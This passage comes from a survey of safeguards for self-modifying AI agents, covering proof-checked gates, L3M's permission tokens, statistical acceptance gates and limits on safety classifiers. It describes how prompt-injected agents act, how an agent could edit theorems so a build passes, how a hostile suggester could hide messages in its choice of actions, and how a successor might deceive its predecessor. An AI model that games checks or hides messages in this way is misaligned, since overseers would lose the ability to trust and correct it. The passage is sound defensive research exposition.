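In *lean-emerald*, a compact version of the code that Amin publishes under the name namin, Lean checks the proofs in advance. The running gate accepts a change only if it is on a list of changes with checked proofs. If the list is empty, the gate rejects even the multiplication rule.

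Amin also proved that if a program does not itself modify the interpreter and gives a result in the original interpreter, it gives the same result after any number of changes the gate accepts. Without this theorem, we would know only that each change was acceptable when the gate admitted it.

The proofs only compare one program with another, so they need no model of the outside world, but this also makes the guarantee narrow. It places no condition on calls that used to fail, so a rule that made (2 3 4) return 0 would also have passed. This could cause harm if other software relied on the error, for instance as a signal to stop. The gate also doesn't require a new rule to be useful.

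### What stays fixed when the gate can change

Each gate in the full interpreter has a policy that defines what a change must satisfy. The policy is also data, and a program can change it through the gate one level up. That gate has its own policy, which a program can change through the next gate. *lean-grey*, another of Amin's programs, takes its design from an older interpreter called Black. Black has endless levels, each created only when a program needs it, so a tower of this kind has no highest gate.

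Lean stays fixed. Its kernel is outside the tower, so nothing in the tower can rewrite it. The code that consults the kernel before each change must also stay in place. The levels can have different policies, but all the proofs are in Lean's theory, and no level has to trust another level's proofs. By contrast, in the endless sequences of theories described earlier, each theory has to establish something about the next.

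The design therefore avoids the problem of self-trust without solving it. A program that proposed replacing Lean's kernel with one that accepts more axioms would face the Löbian obstacle, because Lean would have to prove the soundness of a theory at least as strong as its own.

The same limit applies to the growing logic in *climber*. Amin proved in Lean that the logic stays true however many approved schemas it adds. This theorem would provide much of what is needed to add more reflection schemas later, but the assurance would still come from Lean each time.

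Changeable policies also carry a more ordinary risk. A program might ask to replace the policy "accept only conservative extensions" with "accept everything". The guarantee survives only if the policy one level up forbids this, and that policy needs the same protection from the level above it, and so on. To keep the guarantee, the builders have to impose some condition at every level, which becomes another fixed part of the system. In *lean-emerald*, the list of approved changes comes from outside the tower. Amin regards the general theory of such systems as open, including which systems and gates are incompatible.

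### New tools without new permissions

L3M, a system from Amazon, applies a similar idea to language-model agents that write their own tools. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls the model, for instance through instructions planted on a web page it reads, and ask what the model could then do. As with the suggester, the protection has to work even if the model is hostile.

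A human gives the first agent a grant, a list of permissions such as the folders it may write to and the websites it may visit. L3M turns these permissions into tokens. Every operation on files, the network or other programs requires a matching token, and only one designated part of the code can create each kind of token. An agent can write a request for more permissions, but nothing it writes can create a token.

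When an agent writes a new tool, L3M admits it in three steps.

1. L3M checks that the file has a permitted form, before Lean processes it. After processing, it also checks that the tool uses no unapproved axioms or unsafe code.
2. Lean's type checker compares the tool with its declaration, which lists the kinds of operation it uses. A tool that fetches a web page without declaring network access fails this check.
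3. L3M offers the tool to the model only if the agent already has tokens for everything the tool declares.

For example, an agent might write a tool that searches a folder for unfinished tasks. The tool declares only that it reads files, so it can run without further approval.

A tool is accepted if it can do nothing its author could not already do. Establishing this is much easier than comparing expected utilities, and the agent does not have to write a separate proof, because the type checker works directly on the program. But a tool that passes may still be useless or wrong, and a model under an attacker's control can still do any damage its grant allows.

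### What L3M's theorems cover

Lean has checked theorems about several of the tests that L3M applies. Each one has limits, which Eisenach and colleagues set out.

| What the theorem establishes | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that leads out of the agent's folders | It covers the text of the path; a separate check handles links to other places when the tool runs |
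| An agent never gives a new agent more permissions than it has | It covers the moment of creation; a human can grant more later |
| A tool that L3M admits uses only approved definitions | It covers only the definitions that the tool names directly |
| Undoing a recorded edit restores the earlier contents of the file | Git, the storage program, must return exactly the data it saved |
| An action that L3M cannot undo, and that no token limits, always goes to review | The human must keep the default review setting |

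The trusted base is much larger than these theorems suggest. It includes Lean's kernel and compiler, the Linux kernel, six small files of C code, and ordinary programs such as Git. It also includes the human who writes the first grant. If that person lets one agent read private files and contact any website, L3M will not prevent it.

The theorems also cover the checks separately. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that the checks together confine an agent. In particular, they have not proved that a malicious Lean file cannot affect the computer while L3M loads it. The restriction on the file's form is meant to prevent this, but the evidence that the restriction works comes from tests.

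Writing the theorems down exposed at least one claim that seems obvious but is false: if no agent can give away more than it has, every later agent stays within the first agent's written grant. Lean has checked a counterexample. An agent automatically has rights over its own work and can pass these on, although the written grant does not list them. The corrected theorem includes these extra rights. Trying to prove the claim revealed the error here, whereas in the CLEVER audit, valid proofs often left a wrong specification undetected.

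The theorems protect L3M only as long as nobody changes them. If an agent trying to improve L3M's code breaks a theorem, the build fails, but the agent can edit the theorem so that the build succeeds. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent hold the specifications, under separate permissions, and that every proposed version, including any assumptions its proofs use, be judged against them.

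### Narrowing the channels that remain

An untrusted component must communicate something to be useful, so builders cannot close every channel, but they can limit how much passes through. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles bug reports, any of which may contain planted instructions. Instead of reading a report itself, the agent uses a tool that gives the report to a second model with no permissions of its own and asks whether it describes a fault in a certain part of the software. The tool turns the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear", and only that word reaches the agent.

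A choice among three words carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. Whoever wrote the report can therefore pass at most that much information to the first agent per question, provided that the timing of the reply and any failures carry no more. The answer may still be wrong, since an attacker can turn a "yes" into a "no".

If 1,000 different actions have valid proofs, the suggester's choice among them can carry almost 10 bits of information. A hostile suggester could use those bits to send a message to someone who can observe the agent's actions, even though every action satisfies the target theorem. The verifier could reduce this capacity by accepting proposals only from a short list of permitted actions, but the agent would then have fewer ways to improve on its fallback policy.

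### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work an agent can do under L3M's restrictions. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests whether agents can complete practical jobs on a computer. The model solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once when it could run commands freely in L3M's isolated environment, and 27.0% when it could take only actions that L3M could undo or that were limited by a token.

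The tools that the agents wrote for themselves helped little with this. Without them, the restricted agents solved 24.3% of the tasks, a difference of one task out of 37. Claude Code, an established program for running agents, solved 59.5% with all its permission checks turned off. L3M's restrictions on actions account for only part of the gap, because L3M had not yet been tuned for such tasks and scored well below Claude Code even when it could use commands freely.

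## Whether evidence can replace proof

The designs described so far let an agent change itself only after it has checked a proof. People replace software, hire staff and change their habits without proofs. They rely on tests, track records and judgement, and watch what happens afterwards. If a self-modifying agent could do the same, it would not have to prove that its successor's theory is sound, and the Löbian obstacle would matter much less.

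### Estimating a successor's value

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that a good reasoner needs no special method for approving successors.

1. Suppose that agent A shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do.
2. A considers a plan under which another agent, B, will exist. B may be a new design or a later version of A.
3. The plan's expected utility is a quantity like any other, so A's estimate of it will not be predictably too high or too low.
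4. A therefore gives B's existence the right weight when it decides.

A treats B's conclusions like the opinions of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh, so it never has to establish that everything B concludes is true. It treats its own judgement the same way. Christiano points out that people have no axiom of self-trust either. They trust themselves as far as their record supports it.

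Self-reference then looks less threatening. The earlier sentence λ is true if A gives it a probability below 0.5. If A learns that it gives λ a probability of 0.49, it raises that probability. If A then checked its beliefs again, it would have to revise them again, but each revision is an ordinary response to new information, and A never has to accept a contradiction.

The argument describes what a good estimator would do but does not explain how to build one. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what framework could represent that knowledge. The system of probabilities that Christiano and colleagues designed still allowed endless delay. An agent that treats its own judgement as evidence might do better with the button, though this has not been proved. After a thousand delays, its record would count against the prediction that it will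 press the button later.

### Ten large changes or a billion small ones

The main objection to relying on evidence is that small errors accumulate. Supporters of formal proof imagine a simulated human brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself, using careful human reasoning to decide which are safe. They expect that it would either end up with different values or stop because it realized that such reasoning cannot provide enough confidence. If each change had a one in a million chance of disaster, a billion changes would cause a thousand disasters on average.

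Christiano replies that the original builders need to worry about tens of changes at most, not "billions". Ten improvements of 30% multiply to 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, and an AI that has become more than 13 times as good at designing AI will soon replace the earlier work. If each change had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through ten would be about 90%, and through twenty about 82%.

The agent can collect small changes into batches and test each batch before using it. Christiano estimates that waiting until the changes add up to a 30% gain slows progress by less than 25%. If the edits have independent risks, a batch of a hundred million carries the same total risk as applying them one at a time. Christiano answers that the failures of related edits are highly correlated, and that ordinary software releases also contain many small changes without being almost certain to fail.

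He also thinks dangerous errors are rarer than errors in general. A dangerous error has to change the program's goals while leaving it working almost exactly as intended, and the error has to go unnoticed. Earlier versions can keep running and watch the new one, and an unexpected situation is unlikely to defeat several monitoring systems at once. If a change brings only a small gain, the old version is nearly as capable as the new one and can check its work directly.

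Christiano adds that software errors are hardest to prevent when an adversary is looking for them, and that AI design generally has no adversary. The suggester-verifier design cannot rely on this premise, because it has to work even with a hostile suggester. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that already shares its builders' goals and makes unintentional mistakes.

### Attaching a safety proof to every change

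Other critics accept that proofs are useful but doubt that they require any new logic. In an online exchange about MIRI's research, one critic pointed out that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can decide such facts for every program. The critic suggested that an AI could choose new code that is easy to analyse. For instance, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every move between groups that the new code might cause, and check the list for unsafe ones. The critic also suggested a more general rule, under which the AI would accept a modification only if it came with a proof of safety.

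A defender of the research replied that MIRI's work begins with this rule. The critic believes the rule keeps the AI safe because the AI accepts only changes with safety proofs, and a change with a safety proof is in fact safe. When the AI considers a successor that follows the same rule, it needs to make the same inference, but Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so. This problem is separate from the fact that some safe changes lack proofs, which the critic had already accepted as tolerable.

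How much this matters depends on the change. To replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, the AI can prove, without referring to its own theory, that both return the same list. The critic's method of grouping states also works if the new code is simple enough to follow. Neither method covers a successor that will design its own successors using principles nobody has discovered yet, because approving it requires the AI to trust proofs it will never see.

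### Leaving the question to the AI

If judging successors takes hard thought, Christiano would leave much of it to the AI. A human-level AI is by definition as good as people at assessing whether a system is reliable, so working out the answer in advance only saves some time.

Under this plan, builders might leave out a valid pattern of reasoning. The AI would then treat the pattern as a mistake and design successors that reject it too. Christiano thinks an effective reasoner would recover the missing pattern, because it adopts whatever helps it make correct predictions.

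Another worry is that an AI might become better than people at programming and mathematics, and so be able to redesign itself, before it could judge whether a new version still had the right goals. Christiano finds this unlikely, since an AI that understands why its designs work should also be able to understand why they pursue the goals they do.

Fallenstein answered Christiano in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* and accepted much of the argument. The plan under discussion assumes that builders have an AI with the right goals, human-level reasoning and a clean design that they understand. The AI makes ten or twenty improvements of about 30% each, for a total gain of 13 or 190 times. Each old version stays in place and checks the new one's reasoning for mistakes and for thoughts such as a plan to deceive its predecessor. If the old version finds a fault, it can shut the new one down and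 fix it. Fallenstein agrees that this plan has a good chance of producing an AI that could design a more reliable method for later, more radical changes.

The remaining disagreement is about the first AI. Fallenstein doubts that builders can know it will reason well about problems they have not tested it on. They cannot start a hundred runaway self-improvements and count how many go well. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI which proved fifty interesting theorems would probably keep its goals through runaway self-improvement, but proving theorems exercises only some of the reasoning it would need. People cope with unfamiliar situations, but natural selection may have made human reasoning more robust than that of other intelligent systems.

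Fallenstein would therefore keep something like formal proof for decisions where an error would be catastrophic. An AI writing a database program could choose algorithms by looser reasoning and then prove that the finished program meets its specification. Christiano sees no such special role for proofs. He thinks that reasoning well in new situations is part of making good predictions, and that the usual techniques can deal with failures.

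The discussion below Fallenstein's post raises a more modest option for AI that only helps people with programming. Such an AI could have a small protected layer that only humans can change. The theorem prover Milawa has a layer like this. A user can replace its proof checker with one that accepts a richer language, after proving that every theorem provable with the new checker was already provable with the old one, but the code that makes the replacement stays the same. Later systems that modify themselves based on evidence also keep a fixed part.

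### Keeping changes that score well

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI say that most changes cannot in practice be proven beneficial. Their system instead tests changes to coding agents on programming problems. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The system modifies only the scaffold.

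The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of the agents it has produced. In each round it does the following:

1. It selects parents from the archive, guided by their test scores.
2. Each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding problems.
4. It adds suitable new agents to the archive and discards the others.

Later changes can start from any agent in the archive, so the search can return to an older design when a newer one does not lead to further improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* leaves the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents outside the agents' control.

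Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems reported on GitHub, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only two tools, and that the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A greedy version of the system reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench, so exploring weaker agents seems to have helped.

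A successor paper, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, starts from the finding that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so it judges an agent by its descendants' scores. Descendants' performance is also what makes successors hard to evaluate in Christiano's argument, since much of a successor's value lies in the changes it will go on to make. The original Gödel machine has to prove something about those later changes, while the Huxley version estimates their value from the results so far.

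*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the editing agent more information by letting it compare its attempts at several tasks, or its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. Changing only the scaffold raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the improvement was not specific to one model.

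These scores come from different models and sets of problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) compared several ways of choosing edits under equal conditions, and scored the final agents on problems not used to choose the edits. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the starting agent solved 57.4% of these Polyglot problems. The agent chosen by the Huxley method solved 64.0%, and the one chosen by a new method that scores edits before running them solved 65.2%, so evidence can be used to find real improvements.

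None of this bounds the chance of accepting a bad change, however, and selection by score still suffers from the winner's curse.

### A fixed budget for mistakes

A change can pass a test by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that limits the probability that the system will ever accept a change that doesn't improve its score, however many changes it considers.

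Suppose the gate tests each candidate at the usual 5% level, so that a useless change has a 5% chance of passing. After 40 useless candidates, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, if the tests are independent. Wu and colleagues instead choose a total budget δ for the system's whole life and allow attempt number k an error probability of at most

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

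With δ = 0.05, the first attempt may use 0.05/2 = 0.025 and the second 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. The allowances never total more than 0.05, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and in the sum each subtracted term cancels the next added one. Whether or not the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the separate error probabilities, so it is also at most 5%.

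Every attempt uses up its allowance, even if the change is rejected. If only accepted changes counted, a system could keep trying useless candidates until one passed by luck.

The drawback is that later candidates need stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many test results are enough. The last column of the table uses this formula to show how many are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the average score by 5 percentage points.

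| Attempt | Allowed error probability | Budget used so far | Test results that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.0250 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0455 | 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0495 | 20,100 |

The requirement grows slowly with the number of attempts but quickly as the improvement shrinks. For a gain of 1 percentage point instead of 5, every figure in the last column is 25 times as large. These amounts are enough for one simple test, and a better test may need less.

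Another version of the gate can stop early when the evidence is clear. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, test by test, that the candidate is better. If the candidate is not better, the bets do not favour the gambler, and the chance of ever multiplying the money by 40 is at most 1/40, or 0.025. The gate accepts the first candidate if the money reaches 40 units, and the hundredth if it reaches 202,000.

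The 5% limit holds only if the system fixes the candidate before collecting the test results, installs exactly what it tested and keeps the same score throughout. The results must be a fair sample of the tasks that define the score, and the agent must be unable to alter the test data, the gate or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues call these parts a protected verification layer, and a change to that layer needs a separate justification. Like the fixed verifier described earlier, the gate never has to approve its own replacement.

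Under these conditions, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change improves the score. This answers part of the objection about accumulated error, since the total risk can stay bounded over an unlimited number of attempts. The gate also requires a real improvement, so a result that is "not much worse" fails. Wu and colleagues credit earlier research on medical prediction models with showing that a series of changes can each pass as nearly as good as the last and still add up to a serious decline.

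A total budget of 5% is far too much for a catastrophic failure. On paper, reducing it to one in a million takes surprisingly little extra data, since the formula then requires about 22,700 results on the first attempt instead of 9,500. But the smaller budget means little unless the builders are equally sure that the tests represent what the agent will face in use, because no amount of data from one set of tasks shows how it will behave on a different set.

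In one experiment, Wu and colleagues let a program repeatedly adjust its method for calculating areas under curves. A gate that accepted any change that did well on eight sample tasks let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. They also ran the statistical gate on an image classifier, where it accepted one new version and rejected the next. These two attempts show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to measure its error rate.

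### When a tested change stops being safe

A good test result can also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly improve programs that must check for permission before they act. The initial program checked every time. A typical improved version stored the result and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. It made fewer checks and passed every test.

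The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could depend on someone else's grant. If that person withdrew the grant, the token's version number stayed the same, and the improved program kept acting without permission. The initial program remained correct, but 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had improved became unsafe.

Whether the system recovered depended on how it used its test results. In 48 runs using components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, selection by old scores kept 22 unsafe programs in use, for up to 100 rounds of editing. Every affected archive contained a correct program the system could have used instead. When the researchers updated the stored scores and let the search continue, all 48 runs ended with programs that passed the expanded tests. On a further set of tests, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe, so updating the scores helps only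 with faults that the new tests can detect.

Rejecting bad changes was not enough either. In some cases the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Such systems commonly keep the current program when no proposal passes, which here left a program running that was known to be unsafe. This happened in 14 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editors. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of them, while returning to the initial program restored it in all 14.

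Keeping the current program is a safe fallback only while that program is safe. Even the initial program may fail under new rules, so Zhang and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier program that passes the current tests, and pausing if there is none. In their main experiments, this method ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by over 43%, not counting the cost of testing.

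Proof would not have prevented the original failure, because it would have relied on the axiom that withdrawing permission changes the version number, and the new rules make that axiom false. But unlike a test score, a proof comes with a written list of its axioms, so someone who changes the rules can look for proofs that depend on axioms that no longer hold.

### A ceiling on what classifiers can accept

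Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a large class of evidence-based gates must eventually either let through too many unsafe changes or stop accepting safe ones. These gates are classifiers that label a proposed change safe or unsafe based on some of its measured features.

Let δ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and let TPR, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens's central inequality is

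TPR ≤ C · δ^β

where β is between 0 and 1, and both β and C depend on how different safe and unsafe changes look to the gate. The reasoning has three steps.

1. For each possible set of features, compare how common it is among safe changes and among unsafe ones. Call the ratio ℓ.
2. TPR is the average of ℓ over all unsafe changes, if one counts ℓ as 0 for every change that the gate rejects.
3. If very large values of ℓ are rare enough, a standard result called Hölder's inequality limits this average. When the gate accepts few unsafe changes, few terms remain in the average, and they can't be large enough to make up for it.

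For example, suppose the features reduce to one number with a bell-shaped distribution, and safe changes average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones. Then β can be 2/3 and C is about 2.72. A gate that accepts one unsafe change in a thousand can accept at most 2.7% of safe changes. If it accepts only one in a million, the limit falls to 0.027%.

A gate that runs forever must shrink δ over time to keep its total risk finite. If δ falls as 1/n² at step n, the bound on TPR falls as 1/n^(4/3), so the expected number of accepted safe changes is also finite and the system eventually stops improving. Scrivens proves this for any δ that shrinks like 1/n^p with p above 1. A classifier may be able to avoid this outcome under some slower schedules whose total is still finite, such as 1/(n ln² n).

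The number of safe changes a classifier can accept over any finite number of steps also has an exact upper limit. Scrivens sets a total risk budget of 1 and keeps the separation of one standard deviation. Over a million steps, the best classifier spreads its risk evenly and accepts unsafe changes with probability 0.000001. It can then accept safe changes with probability at most 0.0000872, or about 87 safe changes in total. Over a hundred steps the total is about 9, so ten thousand times as many steps allow fewer than ten times as many accepted changes. Scrivens compares this total of 87 with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies changes mathematically.

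Both totals hold only if all one million proposals are safe. They also count safe changes whether or not they are useful, so a gate could accept half a million safe changes without improving the system.

The ceiling assumes that the gate gets a fixed amount of information about each change. Wu and colleagues' gate can run more tests as its error allowance shrinks. By their formula, about 40,000 test results would still give it a 90% chance of accepting a five-point improvement on its millionth attempt, within the same total error budget of 5%. Scrivens's theorem therefore limits gates that cannot gather enough additional evidence to tell safe changes from unsafe ones, but it does not rule out evidence in general.

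### What Scrivens's verifier proves

The gate behind the figure of 500,000 is a "ball verifier". It starts from a system that has passed a full safety check with some margin m to spare. For a robot, m might be its smallest distance from any obstacle over a fixed list of journeys. The verifier also needs a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the robot's path can shift for a given change in its parameters. It accepts every change smaller than

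r = m / L

A change of this size moves the path by less than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle on any of the listed journeys. If m and L are correct, this is a proof. It does not cover other journeys or show that a change is an improvement.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) applies the method to controlling a simulated robot with 240 parameters. The margin was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so r was about 0.0073. On the same system, eighteen classifiers all failed to combine bounded risk with continued improvement, while the ball verifier accepted no unsafe change.

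The comparison depends heavily on the size of the changes. The total of 500,000 assumes that half of one million proposals fall inside the ball. To get that rate, Scrivens reduced the typical change to each parameter from 0.01 to 0.00033. At 0.01, the verifier would accept fewer than one proposal in a million.

The small steps also limit progress. Within one ball, the robot's performance rose by only 2.95%. To go further, the system has to run the full safety check again and draw a new ball around the improved controller. Ten such balls gave a gain of 10.4%, but in the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. In one of five runs on a harder task with obstacles, the system accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens estimated L by sampling in these runs, which can give a value that is too low. For networks of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also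 calculated values of L that are provably high enough, but they make the ball much smaller.

The theorem about classifiers depends above all on the assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any set of features that occurs with positive probability among safe changes must also occur among unsafe ones. The theorem does not apply to the ball verifier because its test breaks this assumption. Changes smaller than r are common enough to accept, and none of them is unsafe. A classifier that measured the size of each change could apply the same rule. The important difference is therefore whether builders know of a region that contains only safe changes, and the mathematics behind r is one way to find one. Scrivens accepts that the theorem does not apply when builders restrict changes to a region they have already verified.

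The test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, shows how much the results depend on the definition of "safe". Scrivens trained 147,456 additional parameters and counted a changed model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the original value of 16.3. The formula m/L, again using an estimate of L, would have given a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the overall size of the trained parameters. All 50 changes inside the ball were safe by this definition. Of the 100 changes outside it, 92 were also safe, but the verifier would have rejected them. However, a model can predict text very well and still give dangerous advice.

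A larger test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and checked its answers to harmful requests. With ten requests, the ball verifier accepted 79% of 200 training steps, and the full check found no violation in the rest. Scrivens then repeated the training with 50 requests covering five kinds of attack. The verifier still accepted 75.5% of the steps, but the model failed 20 of the 49 full checks. When training ended, the model was not safe by the stricter standard.
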